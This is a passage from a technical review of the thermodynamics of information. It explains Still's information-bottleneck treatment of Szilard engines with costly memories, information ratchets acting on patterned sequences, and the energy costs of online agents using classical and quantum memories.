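If the system also influences the signal, the link between memory and waste can disappear. Brittain and colleagues give the example of two bound molecules, each with two states, where matching states are 3.5 kT lower in energy than mismatched ones. Left alone, the pair reaches equilibrium, where each molecule holds 0.56 nats of information about the other, out of a possible 0.69. Yet the learning rate is zero and nothing is dissipated. Each molecule follows the other as often as it leads, so neither can be identified as the sensor or the signal.

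Most molecular machines fall between this case and a true sensor. Their parts push on one another, and fuel drives at least one of them. Large, Ehrich and Sivak (2021), in *Free-energy transduction within autonomous systems*, show that the excess work one part of such a machine does on another no longer measures dissipation and can even be negative. To get the entropy produced by the driven part, they add the rate at which the driving part's changes raise the mutual information between the two. When the driven part does not affect the driving part, this rate is minus the rate of non-predictive information. With feedback, it can be positive, and the driven part can then absorb heat from the bath while the driving part acts as a Maxwell's demon.

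But more information flow does not always mean more cooling. Matsumoto and colleagues analyzed two trapped particles at the same temperature, whose forces on each other need not be equal and opposite. One particle was cooled most when the second responded to it three times as strongly as it responded to the second. Past a certain imbalance, the first particle began to give off heat, even though the information flow kept growing.

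The central equality also has a quantum version. Grimsmo (2013), in *Quantum correlations in predictive processes*, proved that when a quantum system is correlated with its environment and the environment changes, the extractable work falls by kT times the non-predictive information, now defined with quantum entropies. The proof covers a single change of the environment, assumes that all of the system's states have the same energy, and applies to work extracted from many copies at once. It does not add up the waste over a long process, because in the quantum setting the environment may also change while the system relaxes.

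Grimsmo then separated the lost work into a classical part and a part due to quantum discord, the correlation that no measurement on one side can fully reveal. In a numerical example with two quantum bits, the quantum part was negative from the third update onwards, which slightly reduced the loss, but the total stayed positive. Grimsmo shows that quantum correlations cannot reduce the lost work when the system learns from a classical environment.

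## Choosing what to record when records cost energy

A molecule's energy landscape determines what it retains about a changing signal, but the designer of an information engine can choose what the engine records. A detailed record takes more energy to make than a rough one, and the extra detail may not help the engine extract more work. Susanne Still calculated the minimum energy needed to make a record, the maximum work the engine can extract by using it, and which record yields the most net work.

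### Cost, return and loss

Still's engine has three parts. The work medium, such as the gas in Szilard's box, has an observable property x. The extraction device, such as the partition and weight, can turn heat into work only if its movements fit another property y, which Still calls relevant. The memory's state m depends on x through the probabilities p(m|x), which the designer chooses. In Szilard's engine, x is the particle's position and y is which half of the box the particle is in.

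Before recording, the medium and the memory are uncorrelated and have a total entropy of H[X] + H[M]. Afterwards the total is H[X,M], which is lower by I[X;M]. By the second law, the engine must release at least kT times this amount as heat. If its average energy stays the same, it needs at least as much work:

$$W_{\text{record}} \ge kT\,I[X;M]$$

Some of this information is no use for extracting work. The particle keeps moving, so any detail finer than which half it is in soon goes out of date. Other details last but don't help. If the box had a second partition that could not move, for example, the engine could record which side of it the particle was on, but could not get any work from knowing this. Only the information about y, I[Y;M], is usable. Extraction uses up this correlation and raises the engine's entropy by I[Y;M], so the engine can absorb at most kT I[Y;M] of heat and turn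 it into work:

$$W_{\text{extract}} \le kT\,I[Y;M]$$

Each cycle therefore wastes at least the difference:

$$W_{\text{record}} - W_{\text{extract}} \ge kT\,\big(I[X;M] - I[Y;M]\big)$$

The bound has the same form as the one for non-predictive information, and it is never negative as long as recording x does not disturb y. Some time passes between recording and extraction, so relevant information is always about a later state. Susanne Still describes the result as a generalisation of the 2012 one, in which the relevant variable had to be the next value of the signal. It can now be anything that correlates with what the engine observes.

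Suppose that the engine records which third of the box the particle is in, while the partition stays in the middle. The three outcomes are equally likely, so the record costs at least kT ln 3. If the particle is in the left or right third, the engine can extract kT ln 2. If it is in the middle third, it is equally likely to be on either side of the partition, and the engine can extract nothing. The loss is at least

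$$kT\left(\ln 3 - \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2\right) = 0.637\,kT$$

The table compares this with records that divide the box into other numbers of equal parts.

| Parts | Least cost | Greatest return | Least loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.693 kT | 0.693 kT | 0 |
| 3 | 1.099 kT | 0.462 kT | 0.637 kT |
| 4 | 1.386 kT | 0.693 kT | 0.693 kT |
| 5 | 1.609 kT | 0.555 kT | 1.055 kT |

Reading in thirds takes more energy than reading in halves and returns less. Reading in quarters returns as much as reading in halves but takes twice as much energy.

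### Why one temperature is not enough

The engine in the top row of the table records nothing and wastes no more energy than one that records the correct half. A blurred record of the half does equally well, because it takes less energy to make and lets the engine recover correspondingly less. An engine at a single temperature can at best recover the energy it used to make its record, so minimising waste gives no reason to make one. As Still acknowledges, the minimum is informative only if something else requires the engine to do a job. The 2012 result has the same limitation.

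Still breaks the tie by letting the engine make its record at temperature T and extract work at a higher temperature T′. Still and Daimer (2021), in *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, describe a cycle that does this:

1. The engine records x at temperature T.
2. It isolates the gas from the bath and compresses the box in a direction that leaves the shape of the partition unchanged. This heats the gas to T′.
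3. It connects the gas to a bath at T′ and extracts work.
4. It isolates the gas again and expands the box, which cools the gas to T and returns the work spent on compression.

The memory has to survive the change of temperature, which limits how high T′ can be. Within that limit, the net work per cycle is at most

$$W_{\text{net}} \le kT'\,I[Y;M] - kT\,I[X;M]$$

Recording the correct half now yields net work of k(T′ − T) ln 2 per cycle. This is a fraction 1 − T/T′ of the heat absorbed at T′, which is the Carnot efficiency, the highest possible for a heat engine operating between two temperatures. With T at 300 K and T′ at 600 K, the engine gains about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle. Recording nothing still yields no work, so recording the half is better at any T′ above T. Recording the third yields net work only if T′ is more than 2.38 times T.

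The energy for the net work comes from the temperature difference, as in any heat engine. Few organisms or computers make records at a low temperature and use them at a higher one, so the ratio T′/T is more useful as a way to weigh the value of using a record against the energy needed to make it. At a single temperature, requiring an engine to extract a certain amount of work per cycle can play the same role. The least wasteful memory is then the one with the smallest I[X;M] that provides the necessary I[Y;M]. Varying the required work gives the same family of memories as varying T′/T.

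### The information bottleneck

Dividing the net work by kT′ turns the designer's choice into a mathematical problem:

$$\max_{p(m|x)}\; I[Y;M] - \frac{T}{T'}\,I[X;M]$$

This is the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing data while keeping the information relevant to a chosen variable. In their version, the designer chooses how heavily to penalize I[X;M], whereas in Still's engine the temperature ratio T/T′ sets that weight. At the optimal memory, recording slightly more detail would add T/T′ nats of relevant information for each extra nat recorded.

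Setting the derivative to zero gives three equations that the best memory must satisfy:

$$p(m|x) = \frac{p(m)}{Z(x)}\exp\left(-\frac{T'}{T}\,D[p(y|x)\|p(y|m)]\right)$$

$$p(m) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(m|x) \qquad\qquad p(y|m) = \frac{1}{p(m)}\sum_x p(y|x)\,p(m|x)\,p(x)$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to one. D is the relative entropy between two predictions about y, one from the observation and one from the memory state alone. An observation therefore goes mostly to memory states that give nearly the same prediction as it does. As T/T′ approaches zero, each observation goes to the best-matching state with certainty.

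Each equation depends on the others, so a computer solves them by iteration:

1. Start with a guess for p(m|x).
2. Calculate p(m) and p(y|m) from it.
3. Use these in the first equation to get a new p(m|x).
4. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

A memory that records nothing also satisfies all three equations, so the designer has to check that the solution yields more net work than recording nothing would.

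Other theories also weigh the value of a decision against the cost of information. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived a free energy from axioms, with utility in place of energy and an entropy term for the cost of computation. Without the entropy term, the theory reduces to maximising expected utility. Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, object that such frameworks lack a physical model of the observer. An engine has a much narrower goal than most decision-makers, but both sides of its trade-off are amounts of energy, so the modeller need not invent a utility function.

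### When some observations are useless

In Szilard's box, the particle's position always reveals which half it is in, so the best record is the half. Daimer and Still studied a box in which the observed position sometimes doesn't reveal which side of the partition the particle is on. The partition rises from the floor to half the height of the box, runs level for a width w, and then rises to the ceiling. The engine observes only the particle's horizontal position. To the left or right of the level section, this determines the particle's side. In the middle, the particle is equally likely to be above or below the partition, so its horizontal position gives no information about its side. If the box has a width of 1, the position holds (1 − w) ln 2 nats of relevant information.

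Daimer and Still show that any choice between two options under uncertainty corresponds to some box of this type. To construct the box, the designer sorts the possible observations by how probable each makes one of the options, then shapes the partition to match.

The table gives the costs and returns of several records when the middle takes up 30% of the box. The last column is the temperature ratio above which the record yields net work.

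| What the engine records | Least cost | Greatest return | Minimum T′/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half or right half | 0.693 kT | 0.270 kT′ | 2.56 |
| Left, middle or right | 1.096 kT | 0.485 kT′ | 2.26 |
| Left, or anything else | 0.647 kT | 0.342 kT′ | 1.89 |
| Left or right, with the middle assigned at random | 0.485 kT | 0.270 kT′ | 1.79 |

The first three records are deterministic, meaning that a given observation always leads to the same memory state. Physicists call this coarse-graining. The three-way record captures all the relevant information, but it uses 0.611 kT to record whether the observation was informative, which does not help to extract work. The best deterministic record with two states groups the middle with one of the sides.

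Assigning middle observations to "left" or "right" at random is better than splitting the box into halves. Both records are wrong 15% of the time, so the engine extracts the same amount of work with either. But the random record requires 30% less energy, because a memory state chosen by chance contains no information about the position.

The threshold falls further if the engine deliberately records some of the informative observations wrongly, at random. It then extracts less work, but the energy it spends on memory can fall by more. The minimum ratio drops to 1/(1 − w), or 1.43, although just above this ratio the best memory records almost nothing and the engine gains almost no work. If the middle takes up 40% of the box, an engine with the best probabilistic memory produces net work above a ratio of 1.67, whereas one that can only coarse-grain needs about 2.2.

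### A worked example of the best memory

For a middle of 30% and a temperature ratio of 3, the best memory has three states, "left", "right" and "do nothing". It records all middle observations and a fraction q of the informative ones as "do nothing".

To find q, consider an observation on the left. The state "left" gives exactly the right prediction, so its relative entropy is zero. The state "do nothing" gives odds of 50 to 50, so its relative entropy is ln 2 and the exponential is 1/8. The state "right" excludes the truth, so the observation never goes there. The first equation becomes

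$$q = \frac{p_0/8}{p_0/8 + p_L}$$

where p₀ = 0.3 + 0.7q is the overall probability of "do nothing" and p_L = 0.35(1 − q) is that of "left". Starting from a guess of 0.5, repeated use of the equation gives 0.317, 0.214, 0.170 and 0.153, and the values settle at 1/7, or 0.143.

This memory is in the "do nothing" state 40% of the time and in each of the others 30% of the time. It uses 0.802 kT of energy and returns 0.416 kT′, which is 1.248 kT at this temperature ratio. The net gain is 0.446 kT per cycle, compared with 0.379 kT for the best deterministic record.

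Still and Daimer also showed how to build such a memory from a second one-particle gas. The engine inserts partitions that divide the memory's box into sections of sizes p(m|x), then slowly moves them until the sizes are p(m). The memory's state is the section that holds the particle. The final sizes are the same for every x, so another device can read the memory without access to the original observation.

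In the example, after a left observation, the "left" section starts at 6/7 of the box and ends at 0.3, while the "do nothing" section starts at 1/7 and ends at 0.4. The particle is in the "left" section six times in seven, and compressing that section takes 1.050 kT. Otherwise the particle is in the "do nothing" section, which yields 1.030 kT as it expands. A left observation therefore takes 0.753 kT on average. A middle observation always takes 0.916 kT, because the "do nothing" section starts as the whole box and shrinks to 0.4. The average over all observations is 0.802 kT, so this procedure uses the minimum energy.

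### How many memory states are worth having

As the temperature ratio rises, the best memory gains states at definite points. Daimer and Still found them numerically and then derived formulas. If the middle takes up less than half of the box:

- Below a ratio of 1/(1 − w), it is best to record nothing.
- Between 1/(1 − w) and 2, the best memory has two states and assigns middle observations at random.
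- Above 2, the best memory has three states, one of which stands for doing nothing.

If the middle takes up a fraction w of the box that is less than half, the second transition is at a ratio of exactly 2. If w is half or more, two states are never best, and the memory goes directly from one state to three at a ratio of 1 + log₂(1/(1 − w)), which is 2.74 for a middle of 70%.

The engine's behavior changes abruptly at the second transition. With a middle of 30% and a ratio just below 2, it moves the partition in every cycle and chooses the wrong direction 18% of the time. Just above 2, it moves the partition in only 40% of cycles and never in the wrong direction. Both strategies yield the same net gain at the transition, 0.082 kT. Just above the transition, the engine treats 43% of informative observations as if they were useless, because recording all of them faithfully would take more energy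 than it returned. That share falls to 14% at a ratio of 3 and to under 0.1% at a ratio of 10, where the best memory is nearly the same as the deterministic three-way record.

Probabilistic memories therefore matter most when records require a lot of energy compared with the work they return. Daimer and Still (2023), in *Thermodynamically rational decision making under uncertainty*, point out that most research on information engines maximises the work extracted and ignores the energy the record requires. Experiments typically run at a single temperature, where this strategy can be worse than doing nothing. In the example, it would lose at least 0.611 kT per cycle.

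### A slanted partition and the limits on efficiency

Real observations often give only partial information, as in Still and Daimer's 2021 engine. Its partition is straight but enters the box at an angle θ to the horizontal, and the engine again measures only the particle's horizontal position. The partition spans a range of horizontal positions of width c = cot θ. Across this range, the probability that the particle is on the right side of the partition rises steadily from 0 to 1. Measuring the position more precisely would not remove the uncertainty, because horizontal position only partly determines which side the particle is on.

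The position holds ln 2 − c/2 nats of relevant information. For a partition at 45 degrees, c is 1, so the position holds only 0.193 nats. Recording whether the position is in the left or right half then takes 0.693 kT of energy and yields 0.131 kT′, so about 80% of the recorded information is useless. A finer record captures more of the relevant information. A deterministic record with five intervals of the best widths captures over 93% of it at any slant, but each additional interval adds less than the one before and increases the energy needed.

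The best memories are again probabilistic, and they gain states one at a time as the temperature ratio rises. Still and Daimer found that recording anything becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 1.2 when c is 0.2 and about 3 when c is 1. Both values agree with the threshold of 1/(1 − 2c/3) given by a short calculation for records that hold very little information.

The efficiency of an engine is its net work divided by the heat it absorbs at T′. For an engine that runs infinitely slowly, this is

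$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T}{T'}\,\frac{I[X;M]}{I[Y;M]}$$

It equals the Carnot efficiency only if everything in the record is relevant, which isn't possible with a slanted partition when T′ is above T. The table shows how far below the Carnot efficiency the best memories are.

| Width of uncertain strip | T′/T | Useless nats per relevant nat | Shortfall from Carnot efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | about 0.02 | 2.4% |
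| 1 | just above 3 | about 2 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 10 | almost 4 | over 40% |
| 1 | 80 | about 8 | 10.6% |

For the 45-degree partition, the useless share of the best record grows as the engine becomes more efficient. When recording takes little energy compared with what the engine can extract using the record, it is worth recording a lot of useless detail to get a little more relevant information. The best memory never holds more than it needs for a given amount of relevant information, but the theory favors a small, selective memory only when recording takes a substantial fraction of the energy the record lets the engine extract.

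The theory also leaves out some energy requirements. Every figure assumes infinitely slow operation, and Still and Daimer expect that a time limit would change which memory is best. The designer must also know the probabilities that link x to y. Daimer and Still do not count the energy needed to run the bottleneck algorithm, because it becomes negligible per cycle when an engine uses the same memory rule for an unlimited number of cycles. An engine in changing conditions would have to rerun the algorithm and use more energy each time.

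### Engines that can change what is relevant

All these engines make their records after the partition is in place, so the record cannot influence y. An engine with more control could use more of what it records. Parrondo gives the general limit for an agent that measures a system and then acts on it. The agent can extract at most as much work as the decrease in the system's free energy plus kT I[X;M], which includes all the information in the record. The loss in Still's bound therefore comes from the limits of the extraction device.

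Whether information is relevant depends on what the engine can do with it. Suppose the engine that records which third holds the particle could instantly put a partition on each side of that third, then let the gas push both partitions outwards. It would extract kT ln 3, which is all the energy its record required, and so waste nothing. With a fixed partition, the same record wasted 0.637 kT.

The designer can also keep the memory fixed and choose the device. I[Y;M] cannot exceed I[X;Y], so Still suggests choosing a device whose relevant variable shares as much information as possible with what the engine observes. This is the same criterion as Infomax, which Ralph Linsker proposed in the 1980s for networks that organise themselves in response to sensory input.

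An engine that decides where to put its partition also has to act quickly, because the particle moves after the measurement. Still's derivation of the information bottleneck from an engine leaves the general case, in which the engine can change y, for a later paper. In 2009, before that derivation, Still had already extended the bottleneck to learners that interact with their surroundings. In a simple version described by Still and Daimer, the engine would measure the particle first and insert the partition afterwards, so it would have to predict where the particle will be by then. This requires the particle's velocity, which the engine cannot observe directly and has to work out from at least two successive positions.

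## Memory for sequences and the cost of responding step by step

An engine that must work out a particle's velocity from successive positions needs a memory that spans several observations. So does any device that receives a patterned sequence of symbols from its surroundings. Storing the whole past would always be enough, but most of it is usually redundant.

### Causal states

The standard example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s called the Even Process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. A machine with two states generates it:

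- In state A, the machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it emits a 0 and stays in A. On tails it emits a 1 and moves to B.
- In state B, the machine always emits a 1 and returns to A.

To predict the next symbol, an observer needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. An observer who keeps a list of the last ten symbols can't tell which case applies when all ten are 1s, because the block of 1s may have begun earlier. A longer list makes this rarer but never rules it out. A two-state memory that switches state with every 1 predicts better than a list of any length.

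Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, give the general definition. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In the Even Process, all pasts with an even count belong to A and all pasts with an odd count to B. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the sequence's ε-machine. It is the smallest predictive model whose state an observer can keep up to date from the symbols alone. (The probabilities here are known in advance; estimating them from data is a separate problem.)

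The entropy of the causal states is called the statistical complexity. The Even Process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. The excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, and no model of the sequence can store less. For the Even Process it is also 0.918 bits, because someone who saw only the future could work out the present state by counting the 1s before the next 0.

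### Drawing work from a pattern

Suppose that a tape carries the sequence, with each symbol in a symmetric double well of its own. A device called an information ratchet moves along the tape, one cell at a time, and tries to turn heat into work. If every cell held a 1, it could let each of them slowly become random and gain kT ln 2 per cell. With the Even Process, it can do this only when it knows what a cell holds. Once a 0 has put its memory in step with the sequence, it can treat each cell as follows:

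1. If the cell holds a 1, the ratchet flips its memory from A to B or from B to A. This is logically reversible and need not produce heat.
2. If the memory is now in B, the cell must hold a 1. The ratchet slowly turns the cell into a random bit and gains kT ln 2.
3. If the memory is now in A, the cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the ratchet leaves it alone.

The memory is in B a third of the time, so the average gain is 0.231 kT per symbol. The output tape is a series of fair coin tosses, which can yield no more work.

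Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, give the general limit for ratchets with finite memory:

$$W \le kT\ln 2\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty in bits about the next symbol for someone who knows the entire past. It is 2/3 for the Even Process and 1 for fair coin tosses, so this ratchet reaches the limit. The table compares this ratchet with others that remember something else.

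| What the ratchet remembers | Size of memory (bits) | Greatest work per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.057 kT |
| The last symbol | 0.918 | 0.087 kT |
| The causal state | 0.918 | 0.231 kT |

A ratchet with no memory can exploit only the fact that 1s are twice as common as 0s. Remembering the last symbol takes as much memory as remembering the causal state but yields less than half the work.

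Boyd and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the tape alternates strictly between 0 and 1. Each symbol on its own looks like a fair coin toss, so a memoryless ratchet extracts no work, while the limit for a ratchet with memory is kT ln 2 per symbol. If the symbols are binary and independent of each other, then for any ratchet with finite memory there is a memoryless one that extracts at least as much work. Boyd and colleagues sum this up as "memory leverages memory". They present it as a thermodynamic version of W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics about how far a controller's variety must match that of its inputs. The thermodynamic version is also called requisite complexity.

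Their 2016 ratchets run by themselves, whereas the figures in the table assume that an operator can slowly adjust the energies of the memory and the cell together. A single ratchet with finite memory falls short of the limit, but they expect a long line of ratchets, each working on the previous one's output, to approach it. A ratchet with infinitely many states can even exceed the limit, but only by steadily increasing the disorder in its own memory.

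### The cost of acting on one part at a time

The ratchets in the first two rows lose work because they change one cell without taking account of its correlations with the rest of the tape. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017), in *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, calculated the loss for any device that changes one part of a system and leaves the rest fixed. Let Z be the part before the change, Z′ the same part afterwards and R the rest. If all states have the same energy, an operator who ignores R needs work of at least kT(H[Z] − H[Z′]). An operator who controls everything needs only kT(H[Z,R] − H[Z′,R]). The difference is

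$$W_{\text{local}} - W_{\text{global}} = kT\,\big(I[Z;R] - I[Z';R]\big)$$

with the information in nats. They call this the modularity dissipation. The operator who erased X while ignoring its partner Y lost work in this way. The one-step equality for non-predictive information has the same form, except that there the signal changes while the system stays fixed.

Ordinary circuits are modular, meaning that each logic gate acts only on its own inputs. If a circuit has copied a random bit into a second register, erasing the two registers separately takes at least 2kT ln 2 of energy, while erasing them together can take as little as kT ln 2. *Transforming Metastable Memories* finds that ignoring correlations between memory elements adds dissipation beyond Landauer's bound, and it calculates the dissipation for every gate with two inputs and one output.

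For a ratchet, Z consists of its memory and the current cell. When the ratchet turns a pattern into independent random symbols, the new symbol is correlated with nothing, so the loss at each step is

$$kT\,\big(I[\text{future};\ \text{memory, current symbol}] - I[\text{future};\ \text{new memory}]\big)$$

where "future" means the cells still to come. The old memory and the current symbol together give some information about those cells. Once the ratchet has randomised the current cell, only the new memory can hold that information, and whatever has not passed into it is gone.

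Boyd and colleagues proved that this loss is zero at every step if and only if the memory is predictive, meaning that it holds all the information in the past about the future. A predictive memory must distinguish the causal states, so the statistical complexity is the least memory an efficient extractor can have. A memoryless ratchet loses 0.174 kT per symbol on the Even Process, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

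### Memory for producing a pattern

A generator does the opposite, writing a pattern onto a tape of random bits. For the Even Process this takes at least 0.231 kT of work per symbol, which the tape stores as free energy. The generator wastes more work if its memory holds information about the earlier output that cannot be recovered from its new memory and the new symbol.

The ε-machine of the Even Process wastes nothing when it runs as a generator, because the symbol it has just written and its current state together determine its previous state. If it has just written a 0, it was in A. If it has just written a 1, it was in A if it is now in B, and in B if it is now in A.

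The same design becomes wasteful for the Golden Mean Process, in which 1s never occur next to each other. Its ε-machine differs only in state B, where it writes a 0 instead of a 1 before returning to A. The statistical complexity is still 0.918 bits and the entropy rate is still 2/3 of a bit. But after writing a 0, this machine is always in A and is equally likely to have come from A or B, so the step loses one bit of information about the previous state. Two thirds of the symbols are 0s, so the average waste is at least two thirds of kT ln 2, or 0.462 kT per symbol.

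Another generator of the same sequence wastes nothing. Its memory holds the next symbol it will write, and each step goes like this:

1. Write the stored symbol on the tape.
2. If that symbol was a 1, store a 0. If it was a 0, toss a fair coin to decide which symbol to store.

The symbol on the tape now shows what the memory contained before the step, so no information disappears. Boyd and colleagues call such a memory retrodictive. It carries all the information that past output shares with future output, and no other information about the past. For the Golden Mean Process, this shared information, called the excess entropy, is 0.251 bits. The ε-machine's memory holds 0.918 bits about the past, and the difference of 0.667 bits is the amount the ε-machine wastes at each step.

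Whether predictive memory makes a device more efficient therefore depends on which way the information flows. A device that draws work from a pattern loses work unless its memory is predictive, but a device that generates a pattern can lose work because its memory holds everything that helps to predict the next symbol. The 2012 argument does not cover generators, since it assumes that the system has no influence on the signal. A generator controls its signal completely, so its memory can contain information about a symbol before the symbol is produced.

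Boyd and colleagues proved that a retrodictive memory is sufficient for an efficient generator, but not that it is necessary. They also studied a range of Golden Mean generators between the two extremes and found that the waste fell steadily as the memory stored less information about the past.

These results also suggest that a generator's simplicity does not determine how much work it wastes. Both Golden Mean generators have two states and 0.918 bits of entropy, yet only one of them wastes work. Simplicity does help within a narrower class. In *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proved that no classical memory that depends only on the past needs less work than the causal states, which are the simplest such memory. For instance, an Even Process generator that stores the last symbol as well as the causal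 state wastes an additional 0.462 kT per symbol. It has to overwrite its copy of that symbol at the next step, when it can no longer reach the original on the tape to clear the copy without heat. Earlier research had found that storing unnecessary information about the past wastes energy once. According to Boyd and colleagues, it also wastes energy with every symbol.

### Agents that must answer at once

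Most organisms and control systems both receive a sequence and produce one. Thompson and colleagues model them as agents that answer questions. Each agent follows a strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to any series of future questions, given everything asked and answered so far. An online agent must commit to each answer before it sees the next question.

At each step, the agent finds a question x on an input cell, writes an answer y on an output cell that starts out random, and updates its memory M. It must leave the question unchanged, so that it cannot use the input as fuel. The questions are independent of each other, and any information the memory contains about the future must already be present in the past.

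To find the cost of answering online, Thompson and colleagues compare this agent with more patient ones that collect L questions before answering them all. Let h₀ be the initial entropy of each output cell in bits, hₓ the entropy of each question, and Z the record of the L questions and answers. The entropy is Lh₀ + Lhₓ + H(M) before the block and H(Z,M) afterwards. Landauer's bound applied to the difference gives the least work per question:

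$$\frac{w}{kT\ln 2} \ge h_0 + \frac{1}{L}\Big[I(Z;M) - H(Y|X)\Big]$$

X and Y are the block's questions and answers, and M is the memory after the block. H(Y|X) is the randomness of the answers given the questions. It lowers the work because random answers leave more entropy on the tape. I(Z;M) is the information the memory retains about the block. Among classical agents of this kind, this information is smallest when the memory holds the strategy's causal states, which group all histories that call for the same future behaviour.

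As L grows, the retained information is spread over more and more questions and its cost per question tends to zero. An agent that could wait indefinitely would dissipate nothing, because all of its work would become free energy on the tape. An online agent has L = 1, and its additional cost is

$$w_{\text{online}} = kT\ln 2\,\big[I(Z_0;S_1) - I(Z_1;S_1)\big]$$

where S₁ is the causal state after the exchange Z₀ and before the exchange Z₁. The agent dissipates kT ln 2 for each bit by which its memory tells more about the exchange just finished than about the next one.

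The thermodynamic cost of responding step by step arises because the agent processes its information in separate pieces, not because it acts quickly. In the model, the agent can respond quickly by drawing on a "battery", a supply of bits in a known state. The cost remains even when an operator later collects the used batteries of many agents and resets them together as slowly as necessary.

An agent can have a large memory without dissipating much energy. Kechrimparis and colleagues describe an agent that watches a coin and announces whether each toss matches the one two steps earlier. It has to store two tosses, or 2 bits. One bit comes from the latest exchange, and the next announcement will reveal the other. Both terms in the formula are therefore 1 bit, so the agent dissipates no energy.

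### The question game

Thompson and colleagues illustrate the cost with a game in which Bob questions Alice. At each step he asks either "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?", chosen at random. Alice must repeat her last answer if he repeats the previous question, and answer at random if he switches.

Alice needs to remember the last question and her answer to it. These have four equally likely combinations, so a classical memory holds 2 bits about the last exchange.

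Those 2 bits contain only half a bit about the next exchange. Someone who did not know them would be uncertain by 2 bits, one for the question and one for the answer. Someone who did know them would still be uncertain about the question, and would be uncertain about the answer in the half of cases where Bob switches. That makes 1.5 bits, so the memory has removed 0.5. The online cost is therefore

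$$kT\ln 2\,(2 - 0.5) = 1.5\,kT\ln 2$$

or about 1.04 kT per question. The total work follows from the general bound. An output cell starts with 1 bit of entropy, the memory retains 2 bits and the answer has 1 bit of randomness, so Alice needs 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 units of kT ln 2 per question. An agent with unlimited time to collect questions would need only 0.5.

The heat comes from overwriting the old record. After Alice has answered a new question, the new exchange gives only half a bit of information about the previous one. Erasing the other 1.5 bits from her memory must release heat. A copy of them still exists on the tape, one cell back. A device with access to that cell could use the copy to clear the record without releasing heat, but Alice can act only on the current cell.

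### What a quantum memory saves

Alice can play the same game with a quantum memory of one qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. One measurement of the qubit distinguishes the state |0⟩ from |1⟩, and another distinguishes |+⟩ from |−⟩, two states that are equal combinations (superpositions) of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Alice can answer the question about hunger with the first measurement and the question about sheep with the second. Exactly as the rules of the game require, repeating a measurement gives the same result, switching to the other measurement gives a random result, and each measurement leaves the qubit in the right state for the next question.

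The four records are now the states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩ of a single qubit. Because |0⟩ and |+⟩ overlap, no measurement can tell them apart with certainty, and the memory holds only 1 bit about the last exchange. The work falls from 2 kT ln 2 to 1 kT ln 2. The patient agent's work doesn't change, so the dissipation falls from 1.5 kT ln 2 to 0.5 kT ln 2.

| Questions answered together | Classical work per question (kT ln 2) | Quantum work per question (kT ln 2) |
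|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A quantum memory therefore reduces only the energy needed to answer online, and the questions and answers can still be classical.

Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, proved that the overlap between two memory states cannot exceed the similarity of the future answers they produce, under the series of questions that best distinguishes them. If Alice has just said that she is hungry, Bob can rule out the record "hungry, no" by asking again, so those two states cannot overlap. He has no sure way to distinguish "hungry, yes" from "sheep, yes", because Alice may answer "yes" to either question under both records. Their overlap can be as large as 0.707, the overlap of |0⟩ and |+⟩.

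This leads to the general condition. Thompson and colleagues proved that a quantum agent can beat every classical agent in their class if and only if two things are true:

- The strategy has a pair of causal states that no series of questions could distinguish with certainty.
- The latest exchange affects how likely the agent is to be in one of those two states.

A classical memory keeps two states fully distinct even when the agent's behaviour never fully reveals the difference between them. The Even Process has no such pair of states, since the next 0 always reveals which state the machine was in. The Golden Mean Process has one, and a quantum version of its ε-machine would waste about 0.30 kT ln 2 per symbol instead of 0.67.

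The saving can grow without limit. In one of Thompson and colleagues' examples, an agent reports the position of a particle that wanders around a ring, and one of the two inputs first moves the particle to the opposite side. A classical memory must store the position as precisely as the agent reports it. Nearby positions lead to similar futures, so their quantum states can overlap almost completely. If the particle typically moves 5% of the circumference per step, the quantum memory holds at most 3.7 bits. With 1,024 positions the classical memory holds 10 bits, so the quantum agent saves at least 6.3 kT ln 2 per step. With a million positions it saves at least 16.2 kT ln 2 per step.

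Kechrimparis and colleagues found that one strategy can require more classical memory than another but less quantum memory.

All these comparisons exclude classical agents that make random choices in advance, and such agents do much better. Suppose that Alice stores an answer to each question, reads out the one Bob asks for, and then replaces the other with a fresh coin toss. This follows the rules of the game and still takes 2 bits of memory. But only 1 of those bits carries information about the last exchange, so she needs 1 kT ln 2 per question, the same as the quantum agent. On the ring, an agent that chooses the particle's next position one step ahead has no online cost, however fine the positions are. These agents use the same method as the retrodictive generator. Thermodynamics does not require ruling them out, though doing so makes sense for a memory meant to summarize past experience.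 In these two examples, the quantum advantage is therefore over classical memories that contain only the past. With many possible questions, choosing every answer in advance could take a very large memory.

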